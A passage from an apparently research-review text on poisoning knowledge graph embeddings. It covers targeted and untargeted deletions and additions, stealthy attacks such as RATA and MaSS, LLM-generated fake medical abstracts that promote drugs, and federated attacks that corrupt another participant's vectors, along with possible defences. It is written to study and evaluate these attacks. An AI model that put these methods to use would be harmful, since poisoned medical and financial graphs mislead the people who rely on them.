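For DistMult, choosing the deletions for 100 targets took 0.07 seconds with instance similarity, about 9 seconds with gradient similarity and 79 minutes with the influence function. The slower methods were no more effective. However, instance similarity fails on ConvE, probably because ConvE passes its vectors through a neural network before scoring, and a simple comparison of triple vectors doesn't account for that processing.

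At their most effective, these methods left MRRs between 0.53 and 0.63 on FB15k-237, while random deletions near the target left MRRs between 0.62 and 0.71. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that a group of triples supports each prediction in this dataset. If so, an attacker would have to find and delete the group.

The influential triples are often closely related to the target. According to instance similarity, 13 of the 15 WN18RR facts that TransE had ranked first depended most on a triple with the same relation. In an example from Li and colleagues, who use language models as attackers, the target links "feverish" to "pyrexia" as derivationally related words. Their method ranked the reverse of that triple first on its short list, and the language model selected it for deletion. Symmetric pairs like this could account for much of the damage that a single deletion does on WN18RR.

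The companion paper also adapts its deletion attacks to add triples. Each addition keeps the relation and one entity from the most influential triple and replaces the other entity with the one least similar to it. This is meant to dilute the evidence instead of removing it, and the effect is much weaker. On WN18RR, the best additions left DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 after random additions. Against TransE, they did no better than random ones. Many of TransE's targets in that dataset belong to hierarchies, and Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an extra "has part" link doesn't break the hierarchy, even if it is false.

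### Lowering accuracy across the whole graph

All these attackers know which prediction they want to spoil, but someone who vandalises a public graph may not know what a model trained on it will be used to predict. An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy on all test facts without knowing which facts those are.

Random damage is the natural baseline for judging these attacks. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, randomly altered the graph, the model's parameters or the training labels for five models on five datasets. Changing the labels had a strong effect, changing the parameters had a moderate effect, and changing the graph had little effect.

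Zhao tries to improve on random damage by attacking a graph's logical rules. The attacker can read and change the training graph but cannot see the model or the test facts. The attacker first runs NCRL, a program that learns rules from a graph and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. One such rule is the birthplace composition given above.

To choose deletions, the attacker takes the 50 most confident rules for each relation and finds the stored triples that follow from those rules. If the graph records that Zoe Saldana was born in the USA, and the birthplace rule leads to the same conclusion, that triple is a good one to delete because it is one of the examples from which a model could learn the rule. The premises stay in the graph, so a model that still learned the rule could infer the missing fact. The attack therefore depends on deleting enough examples to weaken the rule.

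To choose which triples to add, the attacker takes the ten least confident rules for each relation and corrupts each one by replacing a relation in its "if" part with another that often occurs on the same entities. The attacker then applies the corrupted rules to the graph and adds some of their conclusions. For example, a rule that people were born in the country where they studied would yield the false triple that James Cameron was born in the USA. A model trained on enough such triples may learn the corrupted rule.

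Both attacks change far more of the graph than the targeted attacks do. In the main experiments, the attacker deletes or adds triples equal to 10% of the training set, or about 8,700 on WN18RR and 27,000 on FB15k-237. Of the seven models Zhao tested, R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which combine information from an entity's neighbours, while RNNLogic and NCRL predict from learned rules. These are the Hits@10 figures for WN18RR, in per cent.

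| Model | Clean | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| ComplEx | 55.8 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| R-GCN | 42.5 | 38.9 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| CompGCN | 53.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
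| NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 43.7 |

Rule-based deletion does more damage than random deletion to every model, most clearly to RNNLogic, but for the first five models random deletion alone causes more than half of the loss. Rule-based additions badly damage both rule-learning models but do less harm than random additions to the two graph neural networks. The advantage of rule-based deletion is even smaller on FB15k-237, where DistMult's Hits@10 falls from 40.4% to 38.5% with random deletions and to 37.5% with rule-based ones. Measured by MRR, random deletions do more damage than rule-based ones to R-GCN and CompGCN on this dataset.

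A smaller test provides the best evidence that the rules matter. Zhao corrupted the rules by swapping in either a relation that often occurs on the same entities or one chosen at random. With random swaps, DistMult's MRR on WN18RR was about 0.40, slightly above its clean value of 0.39. With related relations, it fell to 0.24. The attacker added the same number of triples both times, so the harm came from how well the false triples formed a pattern the model could learn. Hits@10 fell much less, which suggests that many correct answers dropped from first place but stayed in the top ten.

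Zhao also ran the two deletion methods based on triple and gradient similarity with randomly chosen training triples in place of real targets and TransE in place of the unknown model. On WN18RR, both did less damage than random deletion to six of the seven models. A deletion that ruins one prediction may have little effect if that prediction is never queried.

### Choosing triples by the model's confidence

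*When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an untargeted attack that does not need rules. The attacker can submit triples to a link-prediction service and read the plausibility scores it returns. The attacker can also edit a small share of the graph before its owner next retrains the model, but has no access to the model's vectors or gradients.

The attacker scores every training triple, sorts the triples from lowest to highest score and divides them into ten equal bins. They pick triples at random from a single bin and replace the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. The random baseline makes the same kind of replacement in triples picked from the whole graph, so the two attacks differ only in which true triples they corrupt.

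The experiments covered eight models and five graphs, with 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples altered and six random seeds for each setting. Besides FB15k-237 and WN18RR, the graphs were KINSHIP (family ties among 104 entities), UMLS (medical terms) and NELL-995-h100 (a subset of the Never-Ending Language Learning project). DistMult lost the following percentages of its clean MRR.

| Graph | Random, 2% altered | Best bin, 2% altered | Random, 6% altered | Best bin, 6% altered |
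|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 2.7 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| UMLS | 5.1 | 6.9 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| FB15k-237 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| WN18RR | 4.3 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

Across all models, graphs and budgets, the score-based attack did more damage than random changes in 115 of 120 comparisons. The largest loss was 44.5%, for the DualE model on WN18RR with 6% of triples altered, though random changes caused a 30.9% loss for that model.

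This comparison favours the attack because each of the attack's figures comes from the most damaging of the ten bins. Even if the scores carried no information, the worst of ten results would usually show more damage than a single random baseline. The results are also noisy, as DualE lost 37.7% on WN18RR with 2% of triples altered but only 32.4% with 4%.

The location of the damaging bins is more persuasive. On the three densely connected graphs, KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237, the statistically significant losses cluster in the upper half of the scores, with fewer in the highest bin. On the two sparse graphs, they shift towards the lower half. An attacker could use this pattern to choose a bin in advance, though Memariani and colleagues did not test a fixed choice on new graphs.

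Memariani and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing a triple's plausibility from its influence. The highest-scoring triples in a dense graph often have many others supporting the same prediction, so losing one changes little. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring triple may be one of the few facts that fix the position of a rare entity. The explanation fits the results, but they did not measure how much support each triple had.

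The access assumption also needs qualifying, because the team took the scores from a stand-in model trained on the full training graph and never queried a deployed service. An attacker who can read the whole graph could do the same without the service. The scores alone may not be enough for an attacker who has to guess which triples are in the graph.

Memariani and colleagues replace true triples with random ones, while the attacks by Zhao and in the companion paper delete true facts. In every case, the attacker selects a triple for its effect on what the model infers from the graph, and the triple may have no obvious connection with the predictions it damages. Adding "Bob is affiliated with Karl" can hide Karl's link to Joe without mentioning Joe. An exact query for the people Karl is affiliated with would return neither Joe nor Bob, before or after the addition, because the store has no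 "affiliated with" triple from Karl to either of them.

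## Stealthy attacks: poison chosen to look plausible

The attackers described so far chose triples for their effect on a model, with little attention to how odd those triples looked. *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (Banerjee, Chu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RATA (Risk Aware Targeted Attacker), which has to keep the risk of being noticed under a limit. Later attackers also aimed for plausible poison, but without knowledge of the victim model or without direct access to the graph.

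### Exposure risk as a budget

Banerjee and colleagues start from a check that a graph's owner could easily run. The owner already has a model that scores triples, so they can score each new triple and look closely at those with low scores. The exposure risk of adding a triple f is therefore

risk(f) = 1 − s(f)

where s(f) is the plausibility score that the model gives f before the attack. A triple with a score of 0.9 has a risk of 0.1. The attacker has to choose a set of additions D that will

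maximise s_F(f\*) − s_{F∪D}(f\*), subject to risk(D) ≤ B

Here f\* is the target fact, F is the set of stored facts and B is the limit on risk. The subscripts show which data the model trained on, so the attacker maximises the drop in the target's score after retraining. The target is again a true fact missing from the graph. RATA only adds facts, because earlier work on other kinds of graph found that deletions were easy to detect.

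The risk of a whole set can be calculated as either the sum of the individual triples' risks or the highest of them, and the two methods permit very different attacks. Suppose a plausible triple has a risk of 0.1 and lowers the target's score by 0.03, while an implausible one has a risk of 0.6 and lowers it by 0.12. If the summed risk may not exceed 0.6, the attacker can add six plausible triples or one implausible one. The six do more damage, 0.18 in total, if their effects add up. If instead the highest risk may not exceed 0.2, the attacker can't use the implausible triple but can add any number of plausible ones.

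The formula for risk assumes scores between 0 and 1. TransE's scores are negative distances, so they need rescaling, and the choice of scale affects which sets of triples fit the budget. The paper does not explain the rescaling method.

A triple with a low risk of exposure also tends to have less effect. In the formula behind CRIAGE, one of the 2019 attacks, the push from an added triple is proportional to 1 − φ, where φ is the probability the model already assigns to that triple. If φ is the plausibility score, then 1 − φ is the exposure risk, so a triple with half the risk pushes about half as hard. A limit on summed risk then roughly limits the total push, and an attacker can only do better by aiming it well. This suggests that a stealthy attacker will usually need to add more triples. Banerjee and colleagues do not draw this connection, and it is approximate because retraining moves many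 vectors at once.

### How RATA chooses its additions

RATA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out sequences of actions and learns from the reward at the end of each. A sequence begins with the clean graph and the full risk budget. At each step the program adds one triple and subtracts its risk from the budget. The sequence ends when the budget runs out or, with the default settings, after 50 steps. The program then receives

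reward = (1 − 1/T + ε) × (drop in the target's score)

where T is the length of the sequence and ε is a constant below 1. Ignoring ε, the first factor is 0.5 for a length of 2, 0.9 for 10 and 0.98 for 50. The formula favours long sequences because spreading a fixed budget over more triples forces each one to carry less risk. The program gets no reward along the way, since a triple that does nothing alone may be useful once others join it.

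To choose a triple, the program must estimate the final reward each possible addition would lead to. FB15k's entities and relations allow about 300 billion triples (14,951 × 1,345 × 14,951). RATA divides the choice among three neural networks. The first picks the head, the second picks the relation given that head, and the third picks the tail given both. Each network compares only the options for its own position, so the number of comparisons per step falls to 31,247 (14,951 + 1,345 + 14,951).

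This shortcut can still find the best triple if the head network has learned the highest reward obtainable with each head. The head with the highest value then belongs to the best triple, and the other two networks can complete it. In practice the estimates are rough, and choosing a poor head rules out every triple that begins with a better one.

Each reward in RATA's training depends on the target's score after the model has trained on the poisoned graph, and RATA runs 100 sequences per target by default. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the attacker can get these scores on request, and they call the attack black-box because it doesn't use the model's gradients. But no outsider could get a graph's owner to retrain on 100 trial versions of the data. An attacker could choose additions using their own model and a private copy of the graph, but the paper doesn't test whether those additions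 would work on a different model. RATA also represents the state of the graph by the embeddings of its facts, which an outsider wouldn't have.

### Results at equal risk

The experiments used FB15k and WN18, the two older benchmark graphs. Banerjee and colleagues drew one set of 100 targets from the 500 test facts with the highest plausibility scores and another 100 from the 500 with the lowest. They ran the 2019 direct attack and CRIAGE without any limit and measured the total risk of the triples each method added. They then allowed RATA between 70% and 100% of that risk. The table gives MRR for the highly plausible targets, where a lower figure means a more damaging attack.

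| Graph | Model | Clean | 2019 direct additions | CRIAGE | RATA, 80% of the risk | RATA, equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | TransE | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| FB15k | TransR | 0.31 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| FB15k | DistMult | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| WN18 | TransR | 0.44 | 0.30 | – | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| WN18 | DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

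RATA does about as much damage as the 2019 direct attack with four fifths of the risk, and at equal risk it does slightly more damage in most of the reported results. CRIAGE, which works only on models like DistMult, does more damage than RATA on both graphs, clearly on FB15k and by 0.01 on WN18. The DistMult comparison is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which of the two older attacks was used to set RATA's risk limit.

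On the less plausible targets, RATA's advantage over the direct attack at equal risk is at most 0.02. Banerjee and colleagues explain that facts related to an implausible target tend to be implausible too, so using them takes up more of the budget.

They also tried to make the older attacks stealthier by discarding their riskiest triples until the rest fitted the limit. On WN18 with DistMult, lowering the limit weakened those attacks much faster than it weakened RATA. This shows that deleting conspicuous triples afterwards works less well than choosing inconspicuous ones from the start. A stronger comparison would have replaced the discarded triples with safer ones.

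Banerjee and colleagues did not compare RATA with random additions, which accounted for much of the damage in some earlier studies. They also did not try to detect the added triples, so the results show only that RATA scores well on its own measure of risk. Nor did they check whether the added triples were false. A triple that a good model rates as highly plausible may well be a true fact that nobody had entered, in which case a reviewer would be right to accept it.

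### MaSS: a path of believable facts

*MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier attacks for relying on the victim model's internals and for ignoring whether the added facts make sense. Its attacker submits facts to an open graph without knowing which embedding model the graph's users will train. The attack leads the model to predict a false fact, whereas RATA suppresses a true one.

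An attacker can make a model predict a false fact by adding a path, a chain of facts that connects that fact's two entities. To make it predict that drug D treats disease Y, for example, they might add the facts that D acts on a certain protein and that the protein plays a part in Y. Neither fact is about treatment, and both may look unremarkable in a medical graph. A model that has learned how drugs, proteins and diseases usually relate may then predict that D treats Y.

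You and colleagues argue that, when the attacker doesn't know the model, the chance of success depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. TransE's arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose the path goes from h through z to t by relations r₁ and r₂, and the false fact is (h, r, t). Then

h + r − t = (h + r₁ − z) + (z + r₂ − t) + (r − r₁ − r₂)

The first two brackets are the amounts by which the two path triples miss, and the last is the difference between r₁ + r₂ and r. If their lengths are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the false fact can miss by at most 0.4. If other facts keep the entities in positions where the path triples fit badly, this limit is too high to guarantee that the false fact fits well. Path triples that make sense are more likely to fit well in many models, which matters to an attacker who can't test the target model.

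The argument has a limit, at least for TransE, which follows from the same equation. If all three brackets are small before the attack, the false fact is already plausible and the path adds little. The attacker therefore needs triples that are plausible enough for the model to fit after retraining, but that it doesn't already fit perfectly. RATA faces the same trade-off between plausibility and effect. The trade-off is less severe when attacking a system that follows stored links, because adding a link opens a new route however plausible the link already was. You et al. include one such system in their tests, DeepPath, which uses reinforcement learning to find paths through a graph.

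The search for a path must meet two further conditions. The semantic constraints require facts that make sense given the meanings of their entities and relations, which should exclude the mismatched types common among CRIAGE's additions. The attack must also preserve the model's normal performance, so that the model answers certain questions wrongly but still answers others correctly.

You and colleagues tested the method against six embedding models on benchmark graphs including FB15k-237. They report that it succeeded without knowledge of the victim model and preserved the models' normal behaviour. By contrast, Bhardwaj and colleagues' composition attack, which also added two-link paths, did little more damage on FB15k-237 than random additions. But You and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how far a true fact fell in the ranking.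 A model might start predicting a false fact while still ranking the true one highly.

An exact query for drugs that treat Y would still not return D, but a query that joins drugs to diseases through proteins would, because the attacker has added links from D to a protein and from that protein to Y.

### Poison delivered through scientific text

Software builds many medical knowledge graphs from research papers, so an attacker who can't edit the graph can try to plant a paper instead. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), tested this with a program called Scorpius. Given a drug and a disease, Scorpius writes one false abstract intended to raise the drug's rank among possible treatments for that disease.

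The researchers built their graph from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, a database of medical literature. The graph contains 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. The extraction software finds the names of these entities in each sentence, analyses the grammar that connects two names and looks up which relation such wording normally expresses. If different sentences suggest different relations for the same pair, a majority vote decides. A single false abstract can therefore easily determine the relation for a pair that no other paper links, but would usually be outvoted on a well-studied pair.

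Scorpius first decides which false link the abstract should produce. Linking the drug directly to the disease might be too obvious, so the program considers possible links among entities near either of them. It drops links already in the graph and any whose combination of entity types and relation never occurs there. The remaining links each receive two scores:

- The poisonous score estimates how much the link would raise the plausibility of the drug treating the disease. It uses the influence function that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to choose deletions.
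- The concealing score is the link's own plausibility according to the model.

Scorpius converts each link's poison and concealment scores into probabilities across all the candidates and multiplies the two. A link with probabilities of 0.4 for poison and 0.1 for concealment gets 0.04. Another with 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.06, so Scorpius ranks it higher even though it should have only half the effect. RATA sets a fixed limit on risk, while Scorpius can select a slightly suspicious link if it is harmful enough.

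A general language model then writes an abstract around a sentence that expresses the chosen link. A second model, trained on biomedical text, rewrites the abstract while keeping the wording the extraction software needs.

#### How far the drugs moved

Yang, Xu and colleagues tested the stages of this process separately before combining them. They first inserted a single false link between the drug and the disease directly into the graph, without any text. The share of promoted drugs that ranked first for their disease rose from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share that ranked in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. DistMult and ComplEx were more vulnerable than ConvE, which shares many of its parameters across the whole graph.

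They then tested four extraction methods on crude forgeries, made by taking real abstracts and swapping in the names of a drug and a disease that the graph didn't link. Each method extracted a false link for at least 30% of the 2,000 pairs. Replacing 60% of the words at random made the text barely readable, yet the methods still linked at least 20% of the pairs. The methods evidently respond to local wording even when the passage as a whole makes no sense.

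With the complete attack, adding one generated abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. This is a large effect for one document, though a drug in the top 1,000 already ranks above about 94% of the drugs in the graph. The targets were otherwise fairly difficult, because the researchers used the 80 drugs that appear most often in Medline, each paired with five random diseases. In a separate test, they found that rare and new drugs were easier to promote, which fits the earlier finding that an entity with many facts is harder to move.

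The attack also worked best when the owner did little to filter the graph. The researchers built a filter that removes links it classifies as invalid and tested it at three levels of strictness. Drugs still rose substantially at the low and medium levels, but much less at the high level, which also removed many real links and made the graph's predictions worse. A separate filter used GPT-4 to evaluate the text, and 78.2% of the false abstracts passed its strict setting. Human evaluators could not easily distinguish the false abstracts from ones people had written.

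When the attack targeted a particular disease, a graph built from bioRxiv preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more kinds of entity were more resistant, but Scorpius still had a strong effect on a graph of 120,000 entities when filtering was light.

The researchers ran these experiments on their own copy of the literature. They did not publish a false paper or trace one into a working medical database, so the tests show what a false abstract can do once it is in the collection, not how hard it would be to get it there. A preprint server would be the easiest place to plant one, but the main results come from Medline, where an attacker would usually have to get past a journal's reviewers.

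#### Promoting a drug for every disease

Yang, Xu and colleagues also tried to raise a drug's importance across the whole graph, regardless of disease. They measured importance with PageRank, which gives an entity a high score if other important entities link to it. PageRank works from the stored links without any embeddings. Each entity divides its importance among the entities it links to, so the best source for a false link is an important entity with few outgoing links. The attack scores a possible source u as

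PR(u) / (O(u) + 1)

where PR(u) is its importance and O(u) is the number of links that leave it. The extra 1 accounts for the new link. Under this formula, an entity with importance 0.01 and nine outgoing links is worth as much as one with importance 0.002 and a single outgoing link.

A few false links were enough to raise the rankings of many drugs, and the gains levelled off after about ten links. Four of the ten drugs that gained most reached the top ten with only four added links. A generated abstract was less effective than inserting the link directly, and the gap was wider than it had been for particular diseases.

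This experiment shows that poisoning a graph through text doesn't depend on embeddings. Once the extraction software accepts a false link, the link is stored like any other fact, and any program that reads the graph may use it. An exact query for the disease's treatments would return the promoted drug only if Scorpius chose the treatment link itself. A false link to a neighbouring entity might still change a model's predictions.

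### What stealth means, and which checks it evades

These studies use "stealthy" for three properties: making few changes, making changes that look plausible, and leaving the model's accuracy elsewhere unchanged. An attack with one of these properties may lack the others.

| Attack | Changes per target | Does it select for plausible changes? | Does it aim to preserve other predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
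| Bhardwaj and colleagues' 2021 deletions | One | No | No |
| RATA | Up to about 50 by default | Yes, through the risk limit | No |
| *MaSS* | A path of facts | Yes, through plausibility and semantic constraints | Yes |
| Scorpius, for one disease | One abstract | Yes, through the concealing score | No |

Making only a few changes helps an attacker avoid checks that depend on quantity, such as an alarm for unusual numbers of edits or a review of randomly chosen facts. A reviewer who examines a random 1% of a graph has a 1% chance of finding a single false fact, but about a 40% chance of finding at least one if there are 50. Making few changes gives no protection against a reviewer who checks every new fact, and even a single absurd claim would stand out.

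Plausible changes evade a quick human check and filters that reject facts with low scores or mismatched types. They don't hide an unusual number of edits from one account. RATA's reward favours longer sequences, so it achieves plausibility partly by making more changes. A plausible fact may also fail a check against its source, because a reviewer who looks for the experiment behind the claim will not find it.

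An owner who tests the retrained model on a set of known facts and looks for a drop in accuracy will miss an attack that leaves accuracy unchanged outside its target. With 20,000 equally weighted test cases, pushing one correct answer from first place to the bottom of the ranking lowers the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by only 0.00005. The damage would show only if the test set included the attacker's target and the owner inspected that result separately.

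The indirect attack of 2019 instead hid its changes by placing them away from the target, so checking the target's own facts would not reveal them.

A standard definition of robustness can miss the same damage that an average test score misses. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, counts a model as robust to noise if its average loss is about the same on a clean graph and a noisy one. A model with one ruined prediction can easily meet this definition. The survey also defines performance consistency, which requires the average loss on any two subsets of the data to differ by at most a small amount. A subset can contain a single fact, so this test would in principle expose the damage, but hardly any real model could pass it because some true facts are always harder to predict than others. The survey allows for a weaker version limited to certain subsets, which a graph's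 owner could use to test the facts that matter most, such as the treatments for one disease. It found no work on performance consistency in embedding models.

Exposure risk assumes that the owner's filter uses the same scores as the attacker, but a filter built on a different model, or on written rules, might reject triples that RATA rates as safe. Banerjee and colleagues also calculate the risk before the model trains on the added triples, and training raises the scores of whatever the store contains. An owner who runs the check after retraining will probably find the false facts even more plausible than the attacker did.

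Researchers have since studied how to evaluate poisoning attacks, including in *Evaluation Framework for Poisoning Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, a study of machine learning generally, object to reporting average success over randomly chosen targets and argue that researchers should concentrate on the examples that are hardest to poison. Banerjee and colleagues partly do this by reporting plausible and implausible targets separately, as do Yang, Xu and colleagues by comparing common drugs with rare ones. In both cases, the difficulty of the attack varied considerably with the target, which a single average would have hidden.

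## Federated poisoning: how one participant corrupts another's vectors

The attackers described so far had to change their victim's training data, either by editing the graph or by planting text for software to read. In federated embedding, several owners keep their graphs private and share only vectors. An attacker who joins as an owner can alter the others' predictions by sending them false vectors, without changing any facts in their graphs.

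### Averaging the vectors of shared entities

*FedE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several banks with customers in common. Each bank records different facts about the same person and could fill gaps in its own graph more accurately with the others' records, but privacy rules and the banks' own reluctance prevent them from pooling the data.

With FedE, the banks share a vector for each customer instead. A central server keeps a table of all the entities and of which participants hold them. Training then proceeds in rounds:

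1. The server sends each participant the current vectors of the entities in its graph.
2. The participant trains on its own triples, usually for three passes in the experiments, and adjusts both the entity vectors and its own relation vectors.
3. It uploads the entity vectors and keeps the relation vectors to itself.
4. The server averages the uploads for each entity, and the next round starts from those averages.

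If n participants upload vectors e₁ to eₙ for an entity, the new shared vector is

e = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Participants whose graphs lack the entity don't count towards n. The others get equal weight, however many facts they store about it. The server receives no triples, relation names or relation vectors, so it can't check an upload against the facts that supposedly produced it.

Chen and colleagues tested FedE by splitting FB15k-237 among three, five or ten participants, and the NELL-995 graph among three. They randomly assigned each relation to a single participant. With RotatE, a model that treats a relation as a rotation, FedE raised MRR by an average of 5.7% on the three-way FB15k-237 split and 14.2% on NELL-995, compared with training alone. A participant that leaves the group to avoid poisoning loses this gain.

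The overlap between graphs determines how much weight one participant has. In the ten-way split of FB15k-237, the average graph contains 8,340 of the 14,541 entities, so the average entity appears in 5.7 graphs. A single participant therefore contributes roughly a sixth of that entity's averaged vector, rather than a tenth. In the three-way split, the average entity appears in 2.6 graphs.

### How far one upload can move the average

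Suppose three participants upload (1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) for the same entity, and the shared vector is their mean, (1.67, 0). If the third participant is an attacker who would otherwise have uploaded (1, 0), they moved their own vector by 2 and the shared vector by 0.67. With n participants, an attacker who wants to move the mean a given distance in one round has to move their own vector n times as far.

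Repetition makes up for some of this dilution. The two honest participants start the next round at (1.67, 0), and training on their own facts pulls the vector back towards (1, 0). If their training covers half that distance, they upload (1.33, 0). The attacker uploads (3, 0) again, and the new average is (1.89, 0). After many rounds the first coordinate settles at

(3 + 2k) / (1 + 2k)

where k is the fraction of the distance that honest training recovers in each round. With k at 0.5, the average settles at (2, 0). With k at 0.1, it settles at (2.67, 0), close to the attacker's own vector. Real training doesn't pull a vector towards one fixed point, so these figures are only illustrative. They do show how an attacker with a third of the weight could end up with most of the influence, especially over an entity that few facts hold in place.

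### Making another participant predict a false fact

In *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted attack on federated training and describe their work as the first to systematise the risk. Their attacker chooses specific false facts and tries to make the victim's model predict them, but cannot read or edit the victim's graph.

#### Inferring the victim's relations

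The attacker starts by inferring which relations the victim's graph contains, because they need some idea of a relation's vector to know where to move an entity. In TransE, the victim's model predicts (h, r, t) if h + r lies close to t. The attacker can influence h and t through the average, but r stays on the victim's machine. In the drug example from earlier, "treats" has the vector (0, 1) and drug D is at (1, 0). To make the victim predict that D treats disease Y, the attacker has to move Y from (3, 1) towards D + "treats", which is (1, 1).

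Shared entity vectors reveal more about relations than Chen and colleagues expected when they argued that other participants could not infer a graph's triples. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, studied the leak as a privacy problem. A participant can subtract their own upload from the average to recover what the others sent:

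others' vector = (N × average − own upload) / (N − 1)

N is the number of participants. In the worked example, the attacker who uploaded (3, 0) and received (1.67, 0) gets (1, 0), the vector that each of the other two uploaded. In a larger group, the result is the mean of the others' vectors, which obscures any individual victim's vector. The formula also gives the wrong result for an entity that some participants don't hold, unless the attacker adjusts N.

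Entity vectors can then reveal relations, because pairs with the same relation tend to differ in the same way. If a hospital's graph records which drugs treat which diseases, subtracting each drug's vector from the vector of the disease it treats gives roughly the same result. These differences cluster tightly, while the differences between unrelated pairs scatter. Hu and colleagues used this method in an attack by a malicious server, which sees each participant's uploads separately. It worked on TransE and RotatE, but it doesn't suit DistMult or ComplEx, where relations multiply the entity vectors.

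An attacker might also guess relations without using vectors. *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports recovering withheld relations with high accuracy using only the structure of a graph's public part.

#### The shadow model and the uploads

After inferring the relations, the attacker writes false facts that use them and trains a shadow model on those facts. A shadow model is a private stand-in for a model the attacker can't see. This one produces entity vectors under which the false facts look plausible.

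The attacker then uploads poisoned vectors over many rounds. Zhou and colleagues implemented a fixed version of the attack and a dynamic one, which keeps adjusting the shadow model to produce "progressive poisoned updates". The arithmetic above suggests why adjustment helps. An attacker who wants the average to reach (3, 0) and keeps uploading (3, 0) will fall short, because honest training pulls the vector back each time. If honest training recovers half the distance, the attacker eventually has to upload (5, 0) to hold the average at (3, 0). The right upload depends on how far the other participants' training pulls the vector back, which the attacker can only learn by watching the averages change.

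#### What the attack achieved

Zhou and colleagues report a 100% success rate on WN18RR with TransE. They also report high success on other embedding models, with the accuracy of the original task "nearly unchanged". In their example set-up, three participants train TransE on WN18RR with FedE's averaging.

This combination favours the attacker. One participant in three has a lot of influence. Entities in WN18RR have few training facts to hold their vectors in place, even before the graph is split. If the participants divided its 11 relations as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, each would have three or four, and the attacker would have few possibilities to tell apart. TransE also represents relations as simple shifts, the easiest kind to infer from entity vectors. The 100% figure shows that the attack can work completely, but success would probably be lower in a federation of ten well-connected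 graphs.

As with the stealthy attacks on a single graph, a few false predictions barely change the MRR, because it is an average over all the test facts. A participant who judges the federation by its MRR will therefore see no reason to leave.

The attacker needs to join the federation, which could be difficult among a handful of banks and easy in an open project. Holding the right entities is less of an obstacle, because FedE's server builds its table from the lists that participants send, and an attacker could list entities they have no data on.

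### A poisoned model beside a clean graph

In federated poisoning, "transfer" means that the effect of the poison passes from one participant to another. The victim's vectors change, which changes its predictions, but its stored facts stay clean. Elsewhere in machine learning research, the term often means that poison built against one model also works on another.

The victim can therefore check every triple in its graph against a reliable source and find nothing wrong, and exact queries of the graph return the same answers as before. Restoring the graph from a backup doesn't help, since the fault is in the vectors. To remove it, the victim has to restore vectors from before the attack or retrain without the attacker.

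FedE includes a step that might help a victim notice poisoning. After federated training, each participant trains a private model on its own graph alone, and a small linear classifier combines the two models' scores. The private model has never used anyone else's vectors, so a false fact that scores high in the federated model and low in the private one should stand out. But good new predictions will show the same pattern, because participants join a federation to learn things that their own facts don't suggest.

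The classifier could also weaken the poison by giving some weight to the private model's score. However, Chen and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy, and it learns its weights from the participant's own facts. If the federated scores are accurate on those facts, the classifier will tend to rely on the federated score for the attacker's false fact too.

### Robust averaging

A server can limit the effect of extreme uploads by replacing the mean with a rule less sensitive to them. This is called robust averaging. One example is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. For the uploads (1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), the median is (1, 0), so the attacker has no effect.

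This works because the two honest participants agree. If they upload (0, 0) and (4, 0), the attacker has much more room.

| Honest uploads | Attacker's upload | Mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1.67, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) and (4, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.33, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 0) and (4, 0) | (300, 0) | (101.33, 0) | (4, 0) |

The median always stays within the range of the honest uploads, so the attacker can't push it to an absurd value. Within that range, though, the attacker gets exactly the value they want. In the second row, the mean would have given the attacker less control over the result.

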